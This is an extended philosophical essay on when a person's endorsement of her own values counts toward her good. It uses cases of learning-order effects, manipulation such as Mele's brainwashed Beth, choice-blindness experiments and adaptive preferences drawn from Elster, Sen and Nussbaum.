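In *Evidence Order Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson starts from the principle that a person's beliefs should depend on all of her evidence and not on the order in which she got it. Children learn at school that their own country has usually been in the right, and most still favour it after they find out that foreign children learn the same about theirs. Academics' opinions likewise tend to reflect where they went to graduate school. Hanson thinks that someone who notices such an effect in herself has found a mistake and should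 correct for it.

Hanson extends the argument to values. He says that early experiences shape a child's values by giving her information from which she infers what she values, and that this inference can be wrong. When people complain that correcting such errors would violate who they are, he replies that they are only asking to keep their mistakes.

If Hanson is right about values, Ines's weights are two estimates of one quantity. She could work out what weight she would have reached in the other order and move towards the midpoint, 0.5. That is also where she started, so she would have learned nothing from two years of experience about how to weigh art against business. This might be correct if there is a true weight and both years distorted her estimate of it. But if her good depends on what she actually cares about, there may be no such weight, and averaging would give her a third set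 of values. Hanson's argument therefore depends on the evidence reading of endorsement, which he says little to support. Someone who loves her home town knows she would have loved another if she had grown up there, but it would be odd to conclude that she overestimates her own.

It is also unclear how to make the correction. Hanson thinks that a summary of what other people learned usually carries most of the relevant information. One reader objected that this confuses two claims. If a person has carefully considered both A and B, the order should not matter. But it doesn't follow that someone who has considered only A should move towards the opinion of people who considered only B, because she can check her own reasons but not theirs. Sarnoff's results give this objection some support, because participants treated a belief they had formed themselves differently from the same belief in summary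 form. That may be another bias, but it means we can't rely on summaries to cancel the effect of experience.

### Hoping that the paths meet

Perhaps the differences disappear if reflection goes on long enough. Philosophers often describe good reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her particular judgements and her general principles to each other until they fit. In 2021 Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned this into a formal model that a computer can run. The simulated thinker starts with some commitments and picks the theory that best combines fit with those commitments and systematicity, which is roughly the ability to derive a lot from few principles. It then revises its commitments to fit the theory better while keeping them reasonably close to the original ones. These two steps repeat until nothing changes. If several candidates are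 tied for best, the computer chooses one at random, so two runs from the same starting point can take different routes.

In 2023, Andreas Freivogel used the model to test whether different starting points lead to the same outcome. They did not lead to a single outcome, but the process increased agreement. His simulations varied the initial commitments more than the order of the questions, and the simulated thinkers work with abstract sentences and have no life experiences. The results are therefore at most suggestive about people, but it seems plausible that reflection narrows the range of positions without reducing it to one.

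Even if every order of learning led a person to the same values, those might not be the values she ought to hold. Carlsmith considers an idea so infectious that it would win over every version of her who learned enough, whatever the order, and he hesitates to say that she ought to value what they would all then agree on. Agreement is better evidence when different orders could easily have led to different values, and when no idea along the way would have won everyone over regardless of its merits.

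### Relying only on what the paths share

On a more cautious view, one life is better for Ines than another if she would rank it higher whatever order she learned in, and otherwise there is no fact about which is better. Bernheim and Rangel treat reversals in people's choices similarly.

Ines can still get some guidance from what both versions of her agree on. If a design studio offered her 7 points of art and 7 of business, that life would score 7 whatever her weights are, which beats both the painter's life and the founder's life at 0.375 and at 0.625. Both versions would put it first, even though they disagree about the other two. Both would put a life with 2 points of each last. Their agreement can therefore identify a good compromise or rule out a terrible option, but it doesn't help her choose if painter and founder are the only possibilities.

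In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky relied on shared verdicts to propose what a very powerful AI should do on humanity's behalf. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and it would act on the result "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". He called the unpredictability of a person's extrapolated wishes "spread", and he gave wishes with a large spread less influence. He also wanted the AI to require more agreement to act than to hold back. Ines's wish to be a painter has a large spread, so it would count for little, while her aversion to a life that is poor in both respects would count for more.

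The proposal still has to say which paths to include. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. If one acceptable path includes reading that novel, a person's possible selves will no longer all agree that she should ever make sacrifices for others. Leaving the path out restores the agreement, but requires a judgment that the novel corrupts its readers rather than enlightening them. Adding a path can only remove shared verdicts, so the amount of agreement depends heavily on how strict the criteria for including paths are. A few conclusions probably hold under any reasonable choice of paths; Carlsmith doubts, for example, that many of his possible selves would devote themselves to eating bricks.

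### Several answers, and a choice

Others see little harm in the remaining disagreement. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. If Nora could read a novel this morning or go for a run, there may be no fact about which is better for her, and she loses nothing by picking one.

Lukas Gloor, who commented on Carlsmith's essay, argues that deferring to reflection is safe only for people who have no firm convictions yet. He is answering the argument that a person gains by deferring if different paths of reflection lead to the same result, and loses nothing if they don't, because all the outcomes are then on the same footing. Gloor replies that someone who already cares deeply about something could lose that conviction on the way to a more or less arbitrary result, and she has reason to mind that now.

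Horne (2022) took the scale of the problem more seriously. Flipping a coin is a sensible way to choose between two breakfast cereals, but few people would choose between two lives that way. His example is Greenie, who wants health, friends and interesting work, and very much wants to protect the environment. With full information and consistent values, she could become a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology. She could also become a violent eco-terrorist who finds the work absorbing and loves her comrades. The terrorist despises the biologist's comfortable life, and the biologist is horrified by the terrorist. Each is an idealized version of Greenie, so idealization gives her several conflicting advisers instead of one good one. An objectivist can exclude the terrorist because her acts are wrong, but a subjectivist has no obvious justification for using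 a standard that comes from outside Greenie's own attitudes.

Horne considers several ways to choose between them. One is to prefer the ideal self that keeps the most of Greenie's present values, but several selves might tie, and her present values are unreliable, which was the reason for idealizing. The ideal selves could also vote. This would need a voting rule, and Horne suspects that a good enough one exists, but Greenie could almost never work out the result. Even if she did, she might not care about it, since the selves in the majority could have voted for conflicting reasons.

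Horne settles on trusteeship. On this view, if the actual Greenie could survey all her ideal selves, she would choose one of them to be, and she should do what that self would want her to do. Horne gives her the final say, even though idealization was meant to correct her confusion, because every candidate has already passed the tests of information and consistency, so her confusion cannot lead her to choose a bad one. People do something similar when they turn down a job because they would not like who they would have to become to succeed in it.

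This seems right about how people decide, but the order of learning could still change the result. Greenie has to meet her possible selves one after another. If she met the terrorist just after a summer of forest fires, she might feel she had found her vocation, but if she had just spent a week with the biologist, she might feel only disgust. Horne accepts that his solution works only if there is a definite fact about which self she would choose, and the boxcar experiments give some reason to doubt that there is one.

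Carlsmith's version does not depend on that fact. He thinks a person's possible selves are advisers she may listen to or ignore, and that at some point she has to create her values by choosing, rather than try to match an existing standard. If Ines chooses painting in this way, she is not claiming that every better-informed Ines would agree. She can still ask whether she has misunderstood what painters do all day, and still regret her choice.

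Nora can at least test for the simpler effects. During her month off, she started with surgery and compared everything else with it. She could go through the same questions again in a few weeks, starting with the cello. If she reaches the same conclusion, it did not depend on where she began that month. She cannot repeat her childhood, when her father arranged what she met first.

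## Whether a manipulated person's endorsement counts

Nora's father manipulated her slowly, when she was a child with few settled values. Philosophers who ask whether the origin of a preference matters usually start with an adult who is manipulated faster and more thoroughly.

In 1995 the philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two equally talented colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann does philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. After years of careful thought, Beth values many other things more, and she is confident that such long days would ruin her life. Their dean wants her to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (McKenna 2012) quotes a version in which Beth is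 surprised by her new zest for work and decides that her old life must have gone stale without her noticing. When she reflects on her values, she finds that they fully support her new life, and she embraces it wholeheartedly.

A test based only on present attitudes gives the same verdict on Ann and Beth, because their present attitudes are the same. Both women want their love of philosophy to move them, which meets Frankfurt's condition, and both judge the work worth doing, which meets Watson's. More time or better arguments would not distinguish them either, since Mele stipulates that critical reflection would have the same result for each. The one difference full information would make is that Ann would learn she had formed her values herself, while Beth would learn what the dean had done. But this is information about the past, and anyone who thinks it should change the verdict on Beth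 has to explain why.

### Blame and benefit

Most of the literature on such cases is about whether manipulated people are responsible for what they do. Derk Pereboom's four cases, which McKenna summarizes in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, are the best known. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions for responsible action set by the leading accounts, including Frankfurt's.

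1. Neuroscientists produce Plum's reasoning moment by moment, by remote control.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him in advance to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. His home and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He had a normal upbringing, in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom expects people to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no case differs from the next in a way that matters, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. He concludes that if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything.

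Whether Plum deserves blame is separate from what is good for him. Mele describes a contented killer, Chuck, who overnight receives the values of a very gentle woman and starts doing charitable work. According to De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, many people will think that Chuck deserves no credit for it. Still, he is quite plausibly better off. In McKenna's converse example, Beth works on an article through the weekend of her beloved sister's wedding. Her sister might be right to blame her, even if the weekend did Beth no good.

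So conclusions about responsibility do not automatically carry over to well-being. But a subjectivist could still use the proposals about which histories spoil a preference to decide which of a person's attitudes count towards her good. De Marco and Cyr also report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that people's unease about manipulated agents is really about lost autonomy, which he does not think responsibility requires. If he is right, the unease may be more about whether Beth's wants are her own than whether anyone may blame her.

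### Three conditions on a preference's history

L. W. Sumner (1996) thinks that a person is well off when she is happy with her life, provided that her happiness is informed and rests on authentic values. As Hawkins (2015) explains in *Well-Being: What Matters Beyond the Mental?*, values are authentic in this sense as long as learning where they came from would not undermine them.

John Christman's condition for autonomy concerns how a desire developed. In his 1991 version, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational. Quante's *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of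 personal autonomy* (2012) calls this historical element a crucial advance on the hierarchical theories from which Christman began. In 2009 Christman changed the question to whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. She is alienated if she feels constrained by it, wants to repudiate it, and judges that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

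Mele's own condition concerns manipulation that bypasses a person's capacity to assess and revise her values. His full statement, which Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, repeats, says that someone is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

- For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed them.
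- Because of the change, either she cannot bring herself to act otherwise, or she can do so only because of other values that the manipulators implanted.

Now suppose the dean is more careful and has the brainwashers also implant a firm approval of brainwashing. When Beth learns what he did, she thanks him and keeps her values, so they are authentic by Sumner's condition. She might have kept them even without the extra implant, since she could be furious with the dean and still love philosophy. Christman pointed out the same gap in his own account, noting that someone can love being able to play the piano and hate how he was taught.

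Christman's 1991 condition does better at first, because the old Beth would have resisted if she had known. But the dean could have her brainwashed in two stages, making her approve of brainwashing on Monday and love philosophy on Tuesday. On Tuesday, Beth would watch the process and not resist, even though her capacity for reflection is as good as ever and only her opinion of brainwashing has changed. Christman could apply the condition to Monday's change too, since the old Beth would have resisted that. This works for Beth, but only because she had firm views on the matter before Monday.

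A grateful Beth is a harder case for the 2009 condition, because she does not feel alienated from anything. Christman requires that nothing distort her reflection, so he could call the implanted approval a distortion, but he would then need to say why it is one. If the reason is that the brainwashers put it there, the approval's origin is enough to disqualify it, and there is no reason to ask what Beth would feel on learning where it came from.

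Mele's condition is the only one of the three that the extra implant does not affect, because it depends on what happened to Beth and not on what she would say about it. Her gratitude is another product of the manipulation. Its weak point is the clause about consent, since brainwashers could implant a willingness to consent before asking for it. Mele could fairly answer that such consent does not count, but then consent needs a historical condition of its own. The trade-off for this robustness is that the condition covers few people. It requires a sudden change in somebody with long-standing values for which she was responsible, and Nora had no such values to overwrite at twelve.

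### Does the past matter at all?

Frankfurt thinks a person's endorsement can count even if manipulation produced it. He holds that even if a manipulator gives someone an entirely new character, that person is responsible for what he then does with it. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and Frankfurt thinks it makes no difference whether they include another person's plans.

McKenna defends this view, without fully committing to it, using the case of Suzie Instant. A god creates her in a moment as a healthy thirty-year-old with false memories of a normal life, so she believes that she spent years forming her values. The god also makes Suzie Normal, who starts as a zygote and after thirty years reaches exactly the same psychological state. Both face the same choice and make it in the same way. McKenna thinks it would be arbitrary to hold Suzie Normal responsible but not Suzie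 Instant just because one history took thirty years and the other took no time. But Suzie Instant did not form her values any more than Beth did, so if Suzie Instant is responsible, perhaps Beth is too.

McKenna gives two reasons why people resist this conclusion. Ann is responsible for more than Beth is, because Ann is responsible for having become the kind of person she is. The dean also wronged Beth badly, and people may mistake this wrong for a lack of responsibility on her part. McKenna replies to Pereboom by going through his cases in reverse. He argues that an open-minded person should be undecided about whether the ordinary Plum of the fourth case is responsible. If no case differs from the next in a way that matters, that person should also be undecided about the Plum whom neuroscientists control. McKenna calls this a hard-line reply because it means giving up a strong intuition,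 although he claims only that it is unclear whether Plum lacks responsibility.

Mele has a good answer to the comparison with Suzie. His condition requires only the absence of a certain kind of history, so Suzie, who has no history at all, meets it. The brainwashers erased values that Beth had spent years refining, while the god erased nothing of Suzie's. Mele remains undecided about beings like Suzie, but his answer doesn't require him to decide.

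The dean's wrongdoing also doesn't seem to explain the intuition about Beth. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a very gentle woman whom an electromagnetic storm turns into a willing killer overnight. If we doubt that she is responsible, a manipulator can't be the reason, because there isn't one. De Marco rejects Xiaofei Liu's argument that such natural changes should lead philosophers to focus on manipulators instead of bypassed capacities. Whether a storm or a dean caused the change seems to matter even less for a person's good, since if Beth's new life is bad for her, it would be just as bad if lightning had caused it.

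Nobody chooses their first values, which raises a difficulty for all historical conditions. Mele imagines Mickey, a kind little boy who is just becoming capable of responsibility for his actions. Manipulators give him a nasty child's values overnight, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021), McKenna proposes a nonhistorical account for small children to go with a historical one for adults. He thinks a child's first values are just a matter of luck, so how she got them cannot matter. Mele disagrees and thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey, because the boy had learned a little from the consequences of his behaviour and adjusted to them, which gave him some small control over his old values.

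If we treat a person's endorsement as evidence of what is good for her, Mele's remark about learning suggests a better reason to care about history. The dean would have given Beth a love of philosophy whether or not the life suited her. Ann spent years working long days, and if they had made her miserable, she would have had many chances to notice and change course. Her approval is therefore better evidence that the life suits her than Beth's is on the first morning. Beth can gather some of the same evidence by living that way for a few years, although her implanted values will affect what she notices. On this view, it doesn't matter much that a child's first values come from luck, as long as later experience can correct them. Nora has had many chances to find out whether she hated surgery, but far fewer to find out what she missed by giving up the cello.

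This explanation doesn't work on the constitutive reading, so a subjectivist who wants to discount Beth's new values needs another reason to care how she acquired them.

### Persuasion or manipulation

Brainwashing is an easy case, but people also change each other's values with books, arguments and praise. An altruist who learns that Carlsmith's truthful novel would turn him into an egoist may see it as brainwashing, but if he reads it, he will think it showed him a better way to live. It would be useful to be able to decide which view is right without first settling whether egoism is a mistake.

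Carlsmith considers testing for manipulation by asking whether the same method could have instilled any value or belief. The brainwashers' method fails because it could also have made Beth love golf. A speaker who can convince a crowd of anything fails too, and the crowd has little reason to believe something just because he convinced them of it. The novel passes if it works because of what it says about egoism and couldn't be made to work for altruism by changing a few words. But a child comes to love whichever town she grows up in, and few people regard that as manipulation. Carlsmith also notes that the usual objection to all-purpose methods is that they don't track the truth, which doesn't help a subjectivist who thinks there is no truth about values to track.

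Another possible test is whether the influence works through reasons. An argument gives a person something to assess, and she can reject it. The brainwashers gave Beth nothing to assess. The cello teacher's misleading silence also fails this test. The doctors who came to dinner are harder to classify. Their stories may all have been true, and they gave her real reasons to like medicine. But her father chose the guests, and he invited no cellists. So it is not enough for each reason to be good, because someone can mislead a child by controlling which ones she hears.

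The novel is harder to judge, because novels persuade mainly by making things vivid. Brandt wanted people to picture the facts vividly, so vividness alone can't make an influence improper. It would help to know which readers become egoists. If readers who have heard the best replies to egoism convert as often as those who haven't, and careful readers as often as careless ones, then the book's reasons are probably not what changes their minds.

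Finally, one could ask whether the earlier self would consent to the change. The altruist would not agree to become an egoist, and Beth had already refused the dean. This test fits the idea that people should have a say in what they become. But a bigot might also refuse to read an honest book if he knew it would cure his bigotry. Someone who agrees to hear an argument does not usually agree in advance to accept its conclusion, and if she did, she would not need the argument. The test hardly makes sense for a child, since at twelve Nora might have refused to give up the cello but would probably also have refused to go to school.

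Whether the influence worked through reasons seems the most promising of these criteria, because it concerns what the influence did to the person's judgement. It needs to be read strictly, though, because someone tricked into an attitude will often have reasons for it a moment later.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Psychologists have produced this effect in experiments on choice blindness. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked them to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed 13 per cent of these switches at the time, and no more than 26 per cent if one includes those they later said they had suspected.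 They explained the choices they had not made with about as much confidence and detail as the ones they had, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

A slight preference for one stranger's face over another's is shallow. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions instead. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a paper survey. Glue on the clipboard then lifted two of the statements off the page and exposed versions with the opposite meaning, leaving the ratings unchanged. When participants reviewed their answers, 69 per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

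Some participants may just have been avoiding an awkward conversation, so Strandberg and colleagues (2018) checked whether the attitudes themselves changed. They had 140 people answer questions on political issues and secretly altered some of the answers to indicate the opposite position. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results. In that experiment, people with better analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but people more involved in politics did not.

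The experiments show that giving reasons can strengthen an attitude that began as a mistake about oneself. They don't show that the same trick could change a person as much as Beth was changed. Many participants noticed the changes, the researchers followed them for only a week, and a person's attitude to a tax is easier to change than her attitude to her life's work. The participants in the 2018 study came up with their own arguments, some of which may have been good, but they looked for them because they believed they already held the view. Beth does the same when she explains that her old life had gone stale. A strict version of the test about reasons would therefore require that a person hold the attitude because of her reasons, which is hard for her to check by listing them.

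### "You only want that because ..."

Philosophers who ask how a person should respond to learning where her attitude came from have mainly discussed beliefs. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives the example of someone who hears that she is an atheist only because atheists raised her. David Christensen and Katia Vavova, among others, think that a person who learns something like this should sometimes become less confident in her belief. Roger White, Thomas Kelly and others have argued against that view.

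The case for lowering confidence is simplest when a person treats her own response as the reading of an instrument. Let p be Nora's probability, before she reflects, that surgery is the better life for her. Let a be the chance that she would approve of surgery if it is better for her, and b the chance that she would approve of it if it is not. After she finds that she approves, her probability should be

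pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If p is 0.5, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, Nora's approval raises the probability that surgery suits her to 80 per cent. Her aunt then tells her about the cello teacher and the dinners. If Nora concludes that her father's scheme made her approval 90 per cent likely whether or not surgery suited her, a and b are both 0.9 and the probability falls back to 50 per cent. If she thinks the scheme had a weaker effect, so that a is 0.95 and b is 0.6, it falls to about 61 per cent. The news cancels some or all of the support that her approval had provided, but it is not evidence that surgery is bad for her.

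The argument becomes more difficult when the news is about a person's own reasoning. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* discusses a pilot who reads her dials and correctly works out that she probably has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. Ground control then tells her, wrongly but credibly, that she has been suffering from a lack of oxygen, and that pilots in this state do no better than chance at such reasoning. Staying confident seems reckless. But before take-off, she would have said that, given the dial readings, the state of her brain has no bearing on how much fuel there is. Under the usual Bayesian rule, she should therefore ignore the warning. The paper argues that she cannot both treat her reasoning as an instrument and be rationally uncertain about what her evidence supports. It suggests that we keep treating her reasoning as an instrument and stop describing her uncertainty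 as uncertainty about what her evidence supports.

Nora could reply, as the pilot's old self recommends, that her reasons for staying in surgery are about patients, hours and skill, and are as good as they were before her aunt spoke. She would be right about the facts, but her father influenced how much each of them matters to her. Going over the same reasons again would not correct for that influence, just as the pilot could not correct her judgment by rereading her dials while still short of oxygen.

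This way of discounting an endorsement also assumes the evidence reading, because the numbers a and b make sense only if surgery can be better or worse for Nora regardless of whether she approves of it.

If Nora accepts the evidence reading, she can seek an outside check, as the pilot does when she asks ground control to go over her figures. Nora can ask surgeons whose parents wanted them to do something else why they stay in surgery, even though she cannot remove the dinners' influence on her own liking for it.

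## Preferences shaped by culture and by lack of options

No one manipulated Elena, the aunt who told Nora about her father's scheme, into her preferences. She left school at thirteen, as girls in her village did, and married at nineteen. Her husband keeps the money and decides when she may travel, and she eats after he and his guests have finished. Elena has thought about this more than once and believes that a marriage should work this way. When she resents doing the dishes, she disapproves of the resentment. She sincerely and steadily approves of her role, but she has never had another one to choose.

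### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers discuss cases like Elena's in terms that come from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable of the title, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster used it to question utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if he gets no grapes, because he doesn't want any. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he cannot have them, so his not wanting them is a poor reason to keep them from him. Elster called preferences formed in this way adaptive preferences.

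The fox is wrong about how the grapes taste, and tasting them would correct him. If he had simply lost interest in grapes, without any opinion about their flavour, he would have no mistake to correct, and his preference would pass the full-information test.

Elster thinks some adjustment is compatible with autonomy. A person who knows what she cannot have may deliberately cultivate wants she can satisfy, which he calls character planning. Suppose two violinists each lose the use of a finger. One takes up conducting and works at loving it, while the other comes to believe within a month that music was always rather dull. Elster would expect this contrast, because people who adjust without noticing tend to devalue what they cannot have more than they need to, while planners more often learn to value what they have.

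Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster had trouble saying how adaptive preference formation differs from character planning. Both processes have causes, so the difference can't be that one is merely causal. Nor can it be that one is unconscious, since people become hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy. Elster also suggested that higher-order desires guide the character planner, whereas mere drives push the fox in the fable of the sour grapes. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to be obedient, who dislikes washing dishes and wants not to dislike it. If her higher-order desire wins, Elster's suggestion classes the result as character planning. But the higher-order desire may be the one that adapted, to a society with little room for independent women. Elena is in this position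 whenever she scolds herself about the dishes, and some people would say that her resentment is the better guide.

### Standards from the same place

The dean had Beth brainwashed deliberately, and she had old values to compare with the new ones. Elena's village shaped her preferences without anyone planning it. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, allows that if oppression or an unduly limiting environment changed someone's preferences, this might discredit her later view of her own welfare, and that her earlier preferences might then be the ones to go by. But Elena has no preferences from before the village to go back to, unlike the fox in the fable, who wanted the grapes before he called them sour.

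The village also taught her what to look for when she reflects. She asks whether she has been patient and whether people respect her household, and she can answer yes to both. Sen (1987) mentions a more extreme case in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*. Observers had often reported that a typical rural woman in India, asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing her family's welfare. Some authors concluded that the idea of personal welfare does not apply in such societies. Sen replies that people there vary a good deal in how they see themselves, and that political change can alter their views quickly. He adds that undernourishment harms a woman whether or not she has a view about her own welfare, and that not having one helps keep her undernourished.

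The last point depends on Sen's view of how households work. A husband and wife gain by cooperating, but they must also divide what they gain. Sen expects a smaller share to go to whoever would be worse off if the arrangement broke down, seems to contribute less, or values their own well-being less. Elena has little schooling and earns no money, so she would do badly alone and her work is easy to overlook. She also thinks it selfish to consider her own comfort. She therefore gets a smaller share, which leaves her no better placed the next time they divide something, and her daughters may start from the same position. Her role partly shapes her preferences, which then help keep her in that role, even if nobody intends this.

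The fact that a village woman learned her standards from her neighbours is not enough reason to dismiss them. A visitor who thinks every woman should have her own money also learned that from other people. If learning a standard from others were enough to discredit it, nobody would have any standards left for criticizing the village.

### Widows near Calcutta

The best-known figures on adaptation come from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, a year after famine had struck Bengal. Martha Nussbaum cites them from Sen in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2000). Among the widowers, 45.6 per cent described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, and none of them chose "indifferent", which Sen considers the more subjective description. Yet widows in India tended to be especially badly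 off in nutrition and health. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation report less dissatisfaction than their situation warrants, and that a utilitarian who relies on their reports will reach a distorted result.

The gap is too large to ignore, but it has several possible explanations. The widows may have believed that they were well, thought it improper to complain to an official, or judged their health by that of other widows. Nussbaum points out that men used to being looked after by their wives may have felt unusually discontented after losing them, which would explain part of the gap. Course notes from Pomona College raise the possibility that the women had other priorities and were not mistaken about their needs. The argument also relies on what was generally true of widows, rather than on medical examinations of the women who answered.

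Even on Sen's reading, the survey measured what people said about their health, not what they preferred. A widow who wrongly believes she is healthy is like the fox who wrongly believes the grapes are sour. A doctor could correct her belief, and she may want good health as much as anyone does. The figures support Sen's case against measuring deprivation by asking people how they feel, but they can't show that the widows endorsed being deprived.

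For that narrower purpose, Sen has evidence that does not rely on anyone's answers. In 1987 he put the number of women per hundred men at 93 in India and 102 in Africa. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women with the African ratio, and he took the shortfall as a sign of unequal care. Such a shortfall can exist even where very few women complain about their health.

### Judging by history

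Elster offered a simple test for adaptive preferences, which Nussbaum quotes. If a person wants to do something and is free either to do it or not to do it, then necessity cannot have shaped that desire. Elena fails the test because she is not free to live differently. But failing proves little, because a hermit locked in his hut may have wanted solitude all along. Passing also proves less than Elster thought. If the law gave Elena an income and a house tomorrow, she would be free and would pass the test, but her approval would still be the one she formed over forty years without them.

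Colburn thinks autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and that *covert* influence undermines it. An influence on someone's commitment is covert if it would no longer explain the commitment once she knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting some. If they find out, they may drop the desire or think of other reasons for it, but they can't go on wanting ice cream simply because of the flashes. Likewise, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he sees that he thinks so only because he can't reach them. The planning violinist can say exactly why she took up conducting, so the influence on her wasn't covert.

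Perhaps Elena approves of her marriage because disapproving would have been unbearable when she had nowhere else to go. If so, the influence is covert, because she could not sincerely believe that marriages should work this way while thinking that she believed it only because the alternative was unbearable. If Nora suggested this to her, Elena might start to doubt, or she might answer that a house needs one head and that her parents were happy. If those reasons then sustain her approval, the original influence no longer explains it. But she learned those reasons from her village, and the choice-blindness experiments showed how easily people find reasons for a view they never held.

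The test also has an odd result for a woman who resents the same role at thirty, sees that she cannot leave, and trains herself not to mind. Her contentment passes because nothing about this process is covert. Colburn notes the philosopher David Zimmerman's worry that character planning is hard to tell apart from this kind of self-abnegation. Colburn claims only that covert influence is one way to lose autonomy, and he accepts that something may still be wrong with a person's situation without it. His test is useful for deciding whether a preference is a person's own, but a woman whose contentment is entirely her own may still be eating too little.

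### Judging by content

Nussbaum thinks that how such preferences formed can't be what matters most. Children give up wanting to fly like birds, she gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world, and short people give up on professional basketball. None of them is free to do otherwise, and few plan the change, so Elster should find their new preferences suspect. Yet they are usually better off for having adjusted. People under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality had adjusted in much the same way, but they went without something that people have a right to. Nussbaum says that distinguishing the two cases requires a substantive account of justice and of the central human goods.

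Her own account lists central capabilities, such as the ability to be well nourished and to be safe from violence. On this account, Elena's willingness to eat last and to have no money is suspect however she came by it, but her preference for the village over the city is not. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), also starts from a preference's content but adds other conditions. Roughly, she counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that do not support flourishing, and would probably change under better conditions and some scrutiny.

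Subjectivists will object that if eating last is bad for Elena whatever she thinks, her approval counts for little and its origin is a side issue. Nussbaum replies that people who claim to do without a list usually have one. Brandt discussed a man from a newspaper advice column who had grown up poor in the Depression and become wealthy, but who still ate stale bread and bought second-hand clothes. Brandt thought that early deprivation had exaggerated the man's desire for money, and that the desire would shrink once the man understood its cause. Nussbaum asks how anyone could tell that the desire was exaggerated without a view about how much money ought to matter. She is right that the word "exaggerated" assumes such a view, although Brandt could drop the word and just test whether the desire shrinks.

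Voorhoeve suggests building the list from goods that people with quite different values recognize, such as health, leisure and success in one's main endeavours, so it need not come from one culture or one philosopher. Elena would probably accept all of these goods. She might still rank her husband's approval above her own leisure, and the list alone does not show that her ranking is wrong.

### Judging by what she would want with more options

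A subjectivist may ask instead whether Elena would keep her preferences if she had more options. Nussbaum describes women near Mahabubnagar, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they would not have gone back. Nussbaum uses such later judgements as limited support for her list.

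For clean water this is strong evidence. The women had lived with and without the improvements, and it is hard to see how the programme could have tricked them into disliking dirty water. Elena's role is harder to compare. Nobody can give her schooling, an income and a room in the city without also giving her new friends and new ideas about marriage, and after five years she might despise her old life because she had adopted her friends' views. A woman who left the city for a strict religious community might come to despise the city for the same reason. If both women reject the life they left, we learn less about the two ways of life than about the effect of moving.

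A smaller change would be more informative. Elena could have some money of her own while everything else, including her standards and her marriage, stayed the same. If she then began to visit Nora without asking, her earlier approval of asking probably depended on being unable to go. If she kept asking, the reason might still be her husband's displeasure, so the test is better at showing that a preference adapted to limited options than at ruling this out.

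### Judging by injustice

David Enoch argued in *False Consciousness for Liberals* (2020) that the important question about adaptive preferences is whether they are autonomous, and that injustice in how they were formed can make them non-autonomous. This fits many people's reactions. If Elena left school because her village thought girls not worth teaching, her later modesty about her abilities looks suspect. If she left because a flood had destroyed the only school and nobody could rebuild it, the same modesty would look more like making the best of bad luck.

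But people can also acquire admirable preferences from injustice. Vasanti, a woman in Nussbaum's book, stayed for years with an abusive husband and thought of the abuse as part of women's lot. She eventually left, and she now spends much of her time helping other battered women report abuse to the police. She would probably not want to do this if nobody had wronged her, but it would be perverse to discount her wish for that reason. An account like Enoch's therefore has to specify *how* injustice must cause a preference to discredit it. It could say that the preference is discredited only if it helps keep the injustice going, as Elena's modesty does and Vasanti's wish to help other women does not.

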